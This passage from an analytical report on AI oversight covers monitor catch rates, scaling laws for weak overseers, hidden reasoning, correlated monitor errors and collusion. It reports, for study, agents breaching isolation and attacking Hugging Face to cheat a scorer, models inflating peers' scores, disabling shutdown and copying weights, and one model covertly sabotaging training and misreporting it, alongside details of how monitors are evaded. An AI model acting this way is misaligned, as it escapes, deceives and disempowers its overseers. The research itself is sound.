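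All of this assumes that the error rates from the calibration set also apply to the runs being monitored. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when bad runs become more or less common, provided the monitor recognises each kind of run as well as before. That condition may not hold, since catch rates in RH-Detect fell by a quarter or more between datasets. A monitor might also flag more of a new agent's harmless runs just because the agent writes longer reports or uses unfamiliar tools. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-deployment tests that several properties that help monitors are weakening, so a catch rate measured on one model may be too high for its successor. People therefore need to label a fresh sample whenever the agent or the monitor changes substantially.

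## What happens when the monitored agent is more capable than the monitor

When a developer trains its most capable model, every model it already trusts is weaker. This makes it harder to choose between a strong monitor and a trusted one, because the only model that can follow all of the new model's work may be a copy of it. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems by less capable people or models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes the subject as largely theoretical but says this may change before long, since models could soon be writing millions of lines of code that people cannot understand.

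A monitor that isn't upgraded falls behind quickly. If the time horizon of the best agents doubles every four months, then in a year a monitor that matches them today will face agents with eight times its time horizon. How much this matters depends on how fast the monitor's catch rate falls as the gap grows.

### METR's test with hidden side tasks

In January 2026, METR published early results from an experiment on this question. Each agent got a main task, such as looking up an election result or finishing a machine learning exercise, and a side task to complete without alerting a monitor. The six main tasks would take a person from about two minutes to eight hours, and the nine side tasks from about ten seconds to two hours. The side tasks ranged from harmless ones, such as counting the fruits in a list, to risky ones, such as installing a software package with a known security flaw.

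The monitor read the main task and the transcript, but not the instruction for the side task, and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else. METR also ran the agents on the main tasks alone and, for each pairing of agent and monitor, set the probability threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of these runs. METR then counted how often the agent completed the side task without being flagged.

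The rate at which monitors caught agents rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, monitors tended to miss more side tasks as the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's increased. If this pattern holds generally, a developer has to improve its monitor about as fast as its agents to keep the same catch rate.

Monitors caught GPT-5 much more often when they could see its reasoning. Among runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task, the average catch rate across monitors was 52% with the reasoning hidden and 80% with it visible, a rise of 28 percentage points. The summary at the top of METR's post gives a rise of more than 50 points, but that fits the older figures of 30% and 88%, which METR corrected in July 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average rose only from 72% to 78%. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning,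 and the monitors already caught it often without them.

Most monitors described runs accurately, but their mistakes were often errors of judgement, in which a monitor noticed the side task but didn't consider it suspicious enough to flag. As a monitor, GPT-5 caught nearly every run with the clearer and longer side tasks. Most of the runs it missed were ones where the agent could do the side task in its hidden reasoning and leave only a short answer, and METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could be expected to spot those. GPT-5 also missed a few runs that METR thinks a person would have found odd.

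METR calls the work preliminary, and its results could be wrong in either direction. Nobody had trained the agents to hide side tasks, and most behaved quite conspicuously, so a more practised agent might hide them much better. The monitors might also do better with improved instructions, which METR had not tried hard to develop. Some older monitors could not process the longest transcripts. METR counted those cases, which made up 23% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's runs, as if the monitor had found nothing wrong. Newer monitors therefore did better partly because they can read more text.

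The thresholds are also imprecise. With about 120 innocent runs, a threshold set at a 5% false-positive rate depends on only six of them, and in the worst cases the confidence interval for a single pairing was about 50 percentage points wide. The overall trends are more believable than any one pairing's result. METR had too few tasks to tell whether longer ones are harder to monitor, which would matter a great deal for agents that work for days.

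### Oversight as a game between rated players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to describe mathematically how oversight weakens as the gap grows. They treat it as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker system, and a Houdini that tries to get past it. After playing many models against each other, they gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

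1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

The next step was to relate skill in a particular game to general ability. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. They propose a curve with a flat part, a rising line and another flat part. Between general ratings *g*₁ and *g*₂, the rating in the game is

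*E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁)

where *E*₁ is the rating of a model too weak to play properly and α is the slope. If α is 0.5, a gain of 100 general points is worth 50 points in the game. Above *g*₂, more ability makes no difference, much as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The curve fitted reasonably well in a simple counting game, where models stopped improving once they had found the winning strategy.

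Engels and colleagues then used four games that look more like oversight:

- **Mafia:** five villagers, the Guards, try to identify one hidden opponent. General ability helped both sides, but it helped the villagers more.
- **Debate:** a judge, the Guard, decides which of two debaters is right. More capable models were better judges but not better debaters, though on one of the four sets of questions ability hardly mattered for either role.
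- **Backdoor Code:** Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard reviews it. General ability helped Houdini much more than the Guard.
- **Wargames:** the Guard tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping the company that built it, while a third model narrates. More capable models were better Guards but about equally good Houdinis.

Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code mainly because the faults they wrote were more likely to work. Their working faults were no more likely than those from weaker models to escape the reviewer's notice, which is reassuring because the Backdoor Code result looks the most worrying.

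### Chains of overseers

If an agent is too capable for a trusted model to oversee directly, a developer could try using a series of models of increasing capability. The trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

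Suppose that one general point is worth one point in the game for both sides, and that the target system is *D* general points above the first overseer. Suppose also that checking is somewhat easier than evading, so that a Guard has an advantage of *A* points over a Houdini of equal general ability. With *n* equal steps, Houdini's lead at each step is *D*/*n* − *A*, and the chance that the chain succeeds is

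[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))]ⁿ

The table uses *D* = 800 and *A* = 400.

| Steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

Splitting the gap into more steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to fail. The best balance here is four steps, and that chain still fails two times out of three. When the Guard has no advantage (*A* = 0), a single step succeeds about 1.0% of the time and two steps about 0.8%. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is always best in that case, so a chain is useful only for kinds of work where the overseer has an advantage.

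They also applied the method to the four games, using the slopes they had measured. For a target 400 general points above the first overseer, the best chain succeeded 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. It succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, which is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. Success rates fall further against stronger targets.

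A developer would have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If every round has a chance *p* of failing, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *k* rounds is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. That chance drops below one half after seven rounds if *p* is 10%, and after 69 rounds if *p* is 1%.

These percentages don't predict how well real monitoring would work. Engels and colleagues told the models to play deceptive roles, and models may act differently when they deceive for reasons of their own. The hidden faults were often obvious to people, while real attacks can be spread over many files. The debaters always opposed each other, but two capable systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. In Wargames, a model only has to describe an escape, which is much easier than carrying one out. The ratings also depend on human votes, and people may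 vote for a pleasant answer over a clever one.

The chain calculation also treats the steps as independent, although one mistaken approval could make the next more likely. It assumes that a model that passes its step is fully trustworthy as an overseer, but a single pass is weak evidence of that. It also leaves out human auditors, second monitors and safeguards that block or undo an action, all of which could make oversight more reliable than calculated. I trust the argument's structure more than its numbers. The result depends on how much each side gains from extra ability, and developers could measure that for their own monitors and agents.

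### Judging whether research is worth doing

Catching misbehaviour is only part of oversight. A research agent could spend months on a poor idea without breaking a rule, and its overseer would need good judgement to object. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this kind of judgement by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and comparing their choices with those of experienced researchers.

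Such questions have no answer key, so much of the work went into finding pairs of proposals on which the experts agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Discussing the scores and dropping those that researchers were less confident about raised the estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores were at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

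The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. This is only just distinguishable from chance, since random guessing on the 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Nearly all the other models were closer to 50%, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models available for work as agents. The test is too small to rank the models, but its results show no sign that general progress is making them better at matching the experts' choices.

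The human figure is also an approximation. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew the score of a randomly chosen researcher from the other discussion pair, so the two scores they compared often came from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Experts can also agree because they share a mistaken taste, so agreement doesn't show that they are right. Models may be failing in a fairly specific way. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

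*TasteVal* (2026) found almost the opposite for experiments that researchers can score by their results, where the best model beat the expert baseline. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits a common pattern in which models improve fastest where they get feedback on whether they were right. That pattern would leave AI overseers weakest on the questions that people also find hard to settle.

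### If the reasoning can no longer be read

A monitor can become less effective even if it is as capable as the agent. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* points out that how well monitoring works depends on the agent as well as the monitor, since some agents' thoughts are harder to understand. In METR's experiment, hiding GPT-5's reasoning lowered the monitors' performance by 28 points, although neither the agent nor the monitors changed.

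Agents have so far written readable reasoning because they need it to work through long arguments. A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text, so it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, described readable reasoning as a new opportunity for safety, but a fragile one that could disappear in several ways.

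Models are learning to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested Astra on 37 benchmarks with no chain of thought. The earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was that it could do tasks of about 3 minutes half the time this way. The estimate for Astra is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

The Astra figure is very rough. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show its limit. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. Without this assumption, the central estimate was 2.5 hours. A commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on some real tasks of two to four hours, and would say only that the figure is probably above 8 minutes. The direction is still clear despite this uncertainty. Commenters also disagreed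 about the danger. Some thought a few minutes of unseen reasoning would be enough to consider an escape, while another doubted that an hour would be enough to plan one under competent monitoring.

Models may also gain more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI earlier found it reassuring that they were bad at this, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. When it released Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributed this to Astra's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require, which is fortunate for now because elaborate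 sabotage would probably also be complex.

The most drastic change would be a new design that lets models reason at length in their internal state. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, all else being equal, developers prefer designs that need written reasoning until other methods can provide similar insight. This is sensible advice, but developers who follow it would give up a lot if models that reason internally turned out to be much more capable. A company that follows it also gains little if its competitors don't.

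A stronger monitor might not make up for losing access to the agent's reasoning. In the Astra tests, GPT-5.5 and Astra also acted as monitors, with thresholds that allowed 1.5% false positives. When they saw the agent's reasoning and actions, both caught 99% of the bad runs. When they saw only the actions, GPT-5.5 caught 56% and Astra 54%, even though Astra was much better than GPT-5.5 at most other tasks in the set. The monitors had to answer without reasoning in writing first, so a monitor with time to think might do better, but only if the actions contain evidence of the bad behavior.

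*Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, the full version of the UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 report, covers more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. It concludes that oversight currently depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers intervene. Besides hidden reasoning, it considers agents that store memories as numbers instead of text. It describes monitoring actions as a minimum safeguard, which works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating but isn't sufficient by itself. Some companies already use simple probes of a model's internal activity, but the more advanced methods aren't yet ready to replace the oversight that might be lost.

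How bad it would be for monitors to lose access to an agent's reasoning depends largely on two questions that divided the interviewed experts. The first is whether designs with hidden reasoning will take over. If they don't, monitors may keep their best evidence for some time. The second is whether watching and blocking actions can prevent serious harm without that evidence. If so, losing the reasoning would make investigations harder but might not be dangerous. Developers would have to know beforehand that the model itself is safe only if hidden reasoning spreads and the control of actions proves too weak.

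That knowledge would have to come from other methods, and the experts were divided on those too. Some doubted that scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving produce meaningful evidence. The experts also disagreed about whether a model trained to be honest about its own conduct would stay honest in real use, or only in situations like those in its training.

Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, is less pessimistic about the present, writing in a personal comment that AI systems that deliberately do bad things today "can usually be caught". The concern is that developers may be getting used to unusually easy conditions. The report therefore recommends that risk assessments forecast whether the properties they depend on will last, so that developers notice if a safety argument stops holding. It also advises developers to keep some sources of evidence out of training as an independent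 check.

### When checking is easier than doing

The case for optimism is that an overseer doesn't have to be able to do the work in order to check it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the answer. Software can verify every line of a formal proof, no matter how capable the system that found it. If most oversight is like this, a monitor can be much weaker than the agent and still be useful.

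Some of the evidence supports this. In Backdoor Code, the reviewers had a head start, and even the strongest Houdinis could not succeed much more than 50% of the time against the weakest Guards. In Debate, extra ability helped judges but not debaters. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that AI agents produce logs and other intermediate records that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that a company can watch them continuously in a way employees would not accept. Automation could also give researchers more time and better tools for oversight.

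An agent that misbehaves repeatedly has to escape notice every time. If a monitor catches 52% of bad runs and its misses are independent, the chance of getting through four bad runs undetected is 0.48⁴, or about 5%. This is a strong argument that the monitor would probably catch slow, cumulative sabotage. The argument is weaker if the monitor misses the same kind of behaviour every time, and it doesn't apply if a single action does irreversible damage.

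Checking is easier than doing when there is a clear test of success and the test covers everything that matters. Factoring meets both conditions. A program that passes all its tests meets only the first, because the tests may not cover what it does in other circumstances. A reviewer can confirm that a program does its job by seeing it work, but confirming that it never does anything else requires ruling out every other possibility. A program that takes a 64-bit number as input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying a billion of them each second would take almost 600 years. Reading the code is usually quicker, but the reviewer then has to understand it and loses the advantage over the agent.

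A monitor has only its own judgement to rely on when there is no test, as with the proposals in TASTE. The same is true of sandbagging, since a monitor that cannot do a task may be unable to tell whether the agent could have done it better.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human overseers long before any of it is too difficult for them. Even if checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as producing it, when agents produce a hundred times as much as people did, checking it all takes ten times as many hours as people used to spend producing work. Overseers may then start to approve work they haven't understood, and the paper calls such approval meaningless. Such mistakes are especially serious in AI research, because a flaw that ends up in a trained model may be impossible to detect and can require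 retraining to remove.

Developers can make some work easier to check by asking an agent for a formal proof instead of an informal one, small changes instead of one large rewrite, or an experiment that someone else can repeat. This makes the agent slower, and people still have to decide whether it proved the right theorem or ran the right experiment.

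## Shared errors, bias and collusion between AI systems

A monitor as capable as the agent it watches can still give a bad run a low suspicion score. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program fails, then reports that everything works. The monitor may make the same mistake as the agent and consider the test obsolete. It may rate the program highly because it would have written a similar one. It may be persuaded by the agent's explanation. Or it may recognise what happened and cover for the agent. The company sees the same low score in every case, but the remedies differ. For example, hiding the agent's explanations from the monitor helps against persuasion but does nothing about a mistake that both models make.

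### How much a second monitor adds

How many of one monitor's misses a second monitor catches depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ. It is 0 if the errors are independent, and 1 if the two monitors always miss the same runs. When each monitor misses a proportion *p* of bad runs, the chance that both miss the same one is

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap expected if errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each monitor misses 10% of cases and ρ is 0.5, the share of cases both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

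| Correlation between errors | Bad runs that both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 23% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Each monitor has a catch rate of 90% in every row, so testing the monitors separately would not reveal the difference.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The measure therefore has the form

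similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of the questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For yes-or-no questions and equal error rates, this equals ρ. The full version, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), also works for questions with several options. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice.

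Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of others in its group. They compared only models from different developers, so that models trained from one another would not distort the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The data came from multiple-choice tests, and the models are now old.

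*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

More recent work measures what this does to a panel of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The usual correction for correlated samples then gives the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

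9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even with more judges added at this correlation, the panel would never be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two sets, the best judge clearly beat the panel.

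The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same sets was 4.0 to 5.8 votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar contrast in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

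Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models. On open-ended mathematics and coding problems, the share that every model got wrong was 2.5 to 8.3 times the estimates based on pairs. There were almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong. The same difficult science questions showed either pattern, depending on whether the models had to choose an answer or write one. Judging an agent's work is usually more like answering an open-ended question.

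### Monitors from different developers

The usual remedy for shared errors is to choose monitors from different developers, in the hope that different training leads to different mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weights models from five families. The models judged whether fixed claims were true, and the researchers counted how often two models accepted the same false claim.

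Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' judgements with one type of probe. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When the comparison included only models of similar size, pairing different families showed no reliable benefit with either probe.

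The formula for monitors with different miss rates explains why the benefit is so small:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two monitors from one developer each miss 10% of bad runs, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, then 4.2% of bad runs get past both. Replacing one with an equally good monitor from another developer, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 3.3%. But if the replacement misses 15% of bad runs, at the same 0.26 correlation, 4.3% get past both. A company that picks a weaker monitor for variety can easily end up worse off.

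I think the evidence supports using another developer's monitor when it is about as good as the alternative, but not assuming that its errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues found that the rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, a much wider spread than the average difference between model families, so it makes sense to measure the overlap directly. Suppose a company has 200 known bad runs and each monitor misses 20. If their errors are independent, the monitors should share about 2 misses. If the correlation is 0.5, they should share about 11.

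This calculation needs labelled runs, which are scarce. Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check that doesn't need them. An evaluator asks both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made a shared error, even if nobody has looked up the answer. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The check could prove an error in 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one, so passing it is weak evidence that two monitors are right.

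All of these correlations come from short questions and claims. They could be higher or lower for long agent transcripts, so a company such as OpenAI that has several of its own models read each run would have to measure them on those transcripts.

### Favouring similar work

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. A monitor with this bias might be too lenient with an agent built on the same model. The bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own text for being better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Researchers need an independent measure of quality to rule this out.

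Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The evaluated models had also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave a measure of their real accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. It ranked the two models in the wrong order, since Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

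The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across all the judges. Much of this correlation was legitimate, since better models resemble good judges and deserve higher scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The bias also extended to similar models from other developers, so using a judge from a different developer may not remove it.

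However, this experiment cannot fully separate favouritism from shared error. The judges had to rely on their own knowledge, so a judge with the same false belief as the evaluated model would mark its wrong answer as right without favouring anyone. Changing only the label on an answer is a better test for favouritism, because the quality of the answer stays the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels bias AI judges in both directions. A company could similarly hide which model produced a transcript and check whether its monitor's scores change. It could also compare how often the monitor catches equally serious misbehaviour by agents from the monitor's own model family and by agents from other families.

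A model may recognise an action as risky in a new conversation but rate the same action as less risky when asked straight after taking it. A monitor that does well on other agents' finished transcripts may therefore do worse when it checks its own actions as it works.

### How AI readers handled the Hugging Face transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked it mainly to look for clues about how to cheat the test's automatic scorer.

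OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the work. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, often by directing large numbers of sub-agents. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could, but short excerpts made little sense without a lot of context, so they often had to trust the analysis agents' conclusions.

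Some of the errors were simple mistakes about data. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for an early version of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's summary was seriously misleading because it did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues worry that their own picture of the incident may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception. It may also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

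The simplest explanation is persuasion, since someone who reads millions of words of an agent's reasoning, with a justification for every step, may start to see events as the agent did. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and most of the others ran on another OpenAI model, so self-preference or deliberate protection could have produced the same charitable summary. The investigators did not notice the analysis agents lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about agents helping each other might have made the analysis agents more likely to collude.

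Even an impartial monitor depends on an accurate transcript. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified tool results as experiments. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out subtler ones. Using another developer's monitor would not help, because it would read the same false transcript. A developer can guard against this by keeping logs that the agent cannot alter and comparing them with the transcript.

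Wijk and colleagues reply that, without AI, an investigation like theirs would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. But they believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Better prompts helped somewhat. I find the trade-off reasonable for this incident, because the alternative was to leave most of the transcripts unread.

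The investigators' experience also suggests which conclusions can hold up even when the model reading the transcripts is unreliable. They took a random sample of 100 messages between the agents, of which 15 concerned the attack. In the roughly 285 transcripts they had at first, they could find the agent that wrote the message for only 3 of those 15, so many important transcripts were missing. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Another sample suggested that the agents in this larger collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The investigators could check completeness this way because each message either had an identifiable author in the collection or did not. Judging whether an agent meant to deceive someone requires interpretation, and for that they had to rely much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading.

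### Models that protect other models

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether a model will deliberately cover for another. The best known is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. Kahn (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. A "critic" model worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain, either evaluating another model or managing the files containing that model's weights. If the critic did its job properly, the company would shut the other model down. Nobody asked the critic to prevent the shutdown. It only learned how the two models had worked together before, from company files or its own stored memory.

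All eight models tested sometimes protected the other model from shutdown. They raised its scores above the shutdown threshold, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the other model had been a good partner. The models were less protective when the two had worked together badly, but they still showed some protection. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly and argued that the shutdown was unethical. An open refusal from a monitor is much less dangerous than a false score, because the company knows that the monitor hasn't given an assessment.

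*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests with five of the models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size varied. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their unchanged software, possibly because Google had changed the model. The 99.7% figure is therefore best read as the result for one version in one scenario.

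The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. Models protected the employee about as often as they had an AI system. This result is evidence against a special loyalty between AI systems. It fits better with an exaggerated reluctance to cause harm, or with a general habit of helping a colleague in trouble.

The original researchers mention role-play as another possible explanation. The scenarios contain a partner with a trust score, a threat and an easy way to prevent it, and a model trained on human stories may continue the story as a human author would. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind found something related when it studied models that resist their own shutdown. Earlier tests had used prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was, and without that language the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the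 Berkeley research, said that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also saw Gemini 3.1 Pro copy another model's weights when it ran in software that companies use, although the situation was still invented.

The experiments give better evidence that models know what they are doing than of why they do it. Some models scored the other model accurately only when they believed people were watching, and otherwise inflated its score, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. In the replication, an AI classifier examined Kimi K2.5's reasoning in the runs where it misbehaved and found that in 99% of them the model had noticed the conflict with its instructions and given a justification. But a model playing a character in a story could also notice a conflict and hide something. To show a lasting aim, researchers would need to find the same behaviour across very different situations,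 including ordinary work with no dramatic setup.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, look more closely at intent, asking what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning and how small changes to the scenario affected it. In one simulation, a research agent had objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the training run ineffective, then wrote a summary that presented it as a success. Its reasoning showed that it had considered mentioning the change and decided not to. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked directly whether the run had used the approved settings.

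Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once in 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. Most models sometimes intervened openly. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that the situation might be a test. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so there is no clear sign that suspecting a test caused the sabotage. But 20 runs are too few to settle the question, and a model can suspect a test without saying so. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates don't predict what happens in normal use.

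For someone designing a monitor, what triggers the behaviour matters more than the motive. In the Berkeley scenarios that involved scoring, the critic had information that a low score would shut the other model down. A monitor usually doesn't need this information, or a history of its dealings with the agent. Withholding both is an easy precaution whether the cause is role-play, reluctance to harm or something more deliberate, but it may not be enough, since a capable monitor could infer the consequences. Another easy safeguard is to ask a model directly what it did and what it left out, as in the questions that exposed the hidden change in the simulation.

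### When every agent leaves the checking to another

A group of agents can also overlook a danger even when none of them is protecting another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built on the same model. In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight coders.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the other 73, the average would be $1,445. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower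 costs.

Teams built on Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis than a single agent using the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, was a poor guide to how a team would behave.

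An AI annotator searched the transcripts for the reason and found that, in the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix the problem if they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the human tendency to do less when others are present. Each coder kept to its own part, as users often want agents to do, but no agent took responsibility for the safety of the whole program.

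Across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The annotator was itself a Claude model and had access to the outcome of each run, which may have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Differences in testing and repair were also a weaker explanation for the results of the news task.

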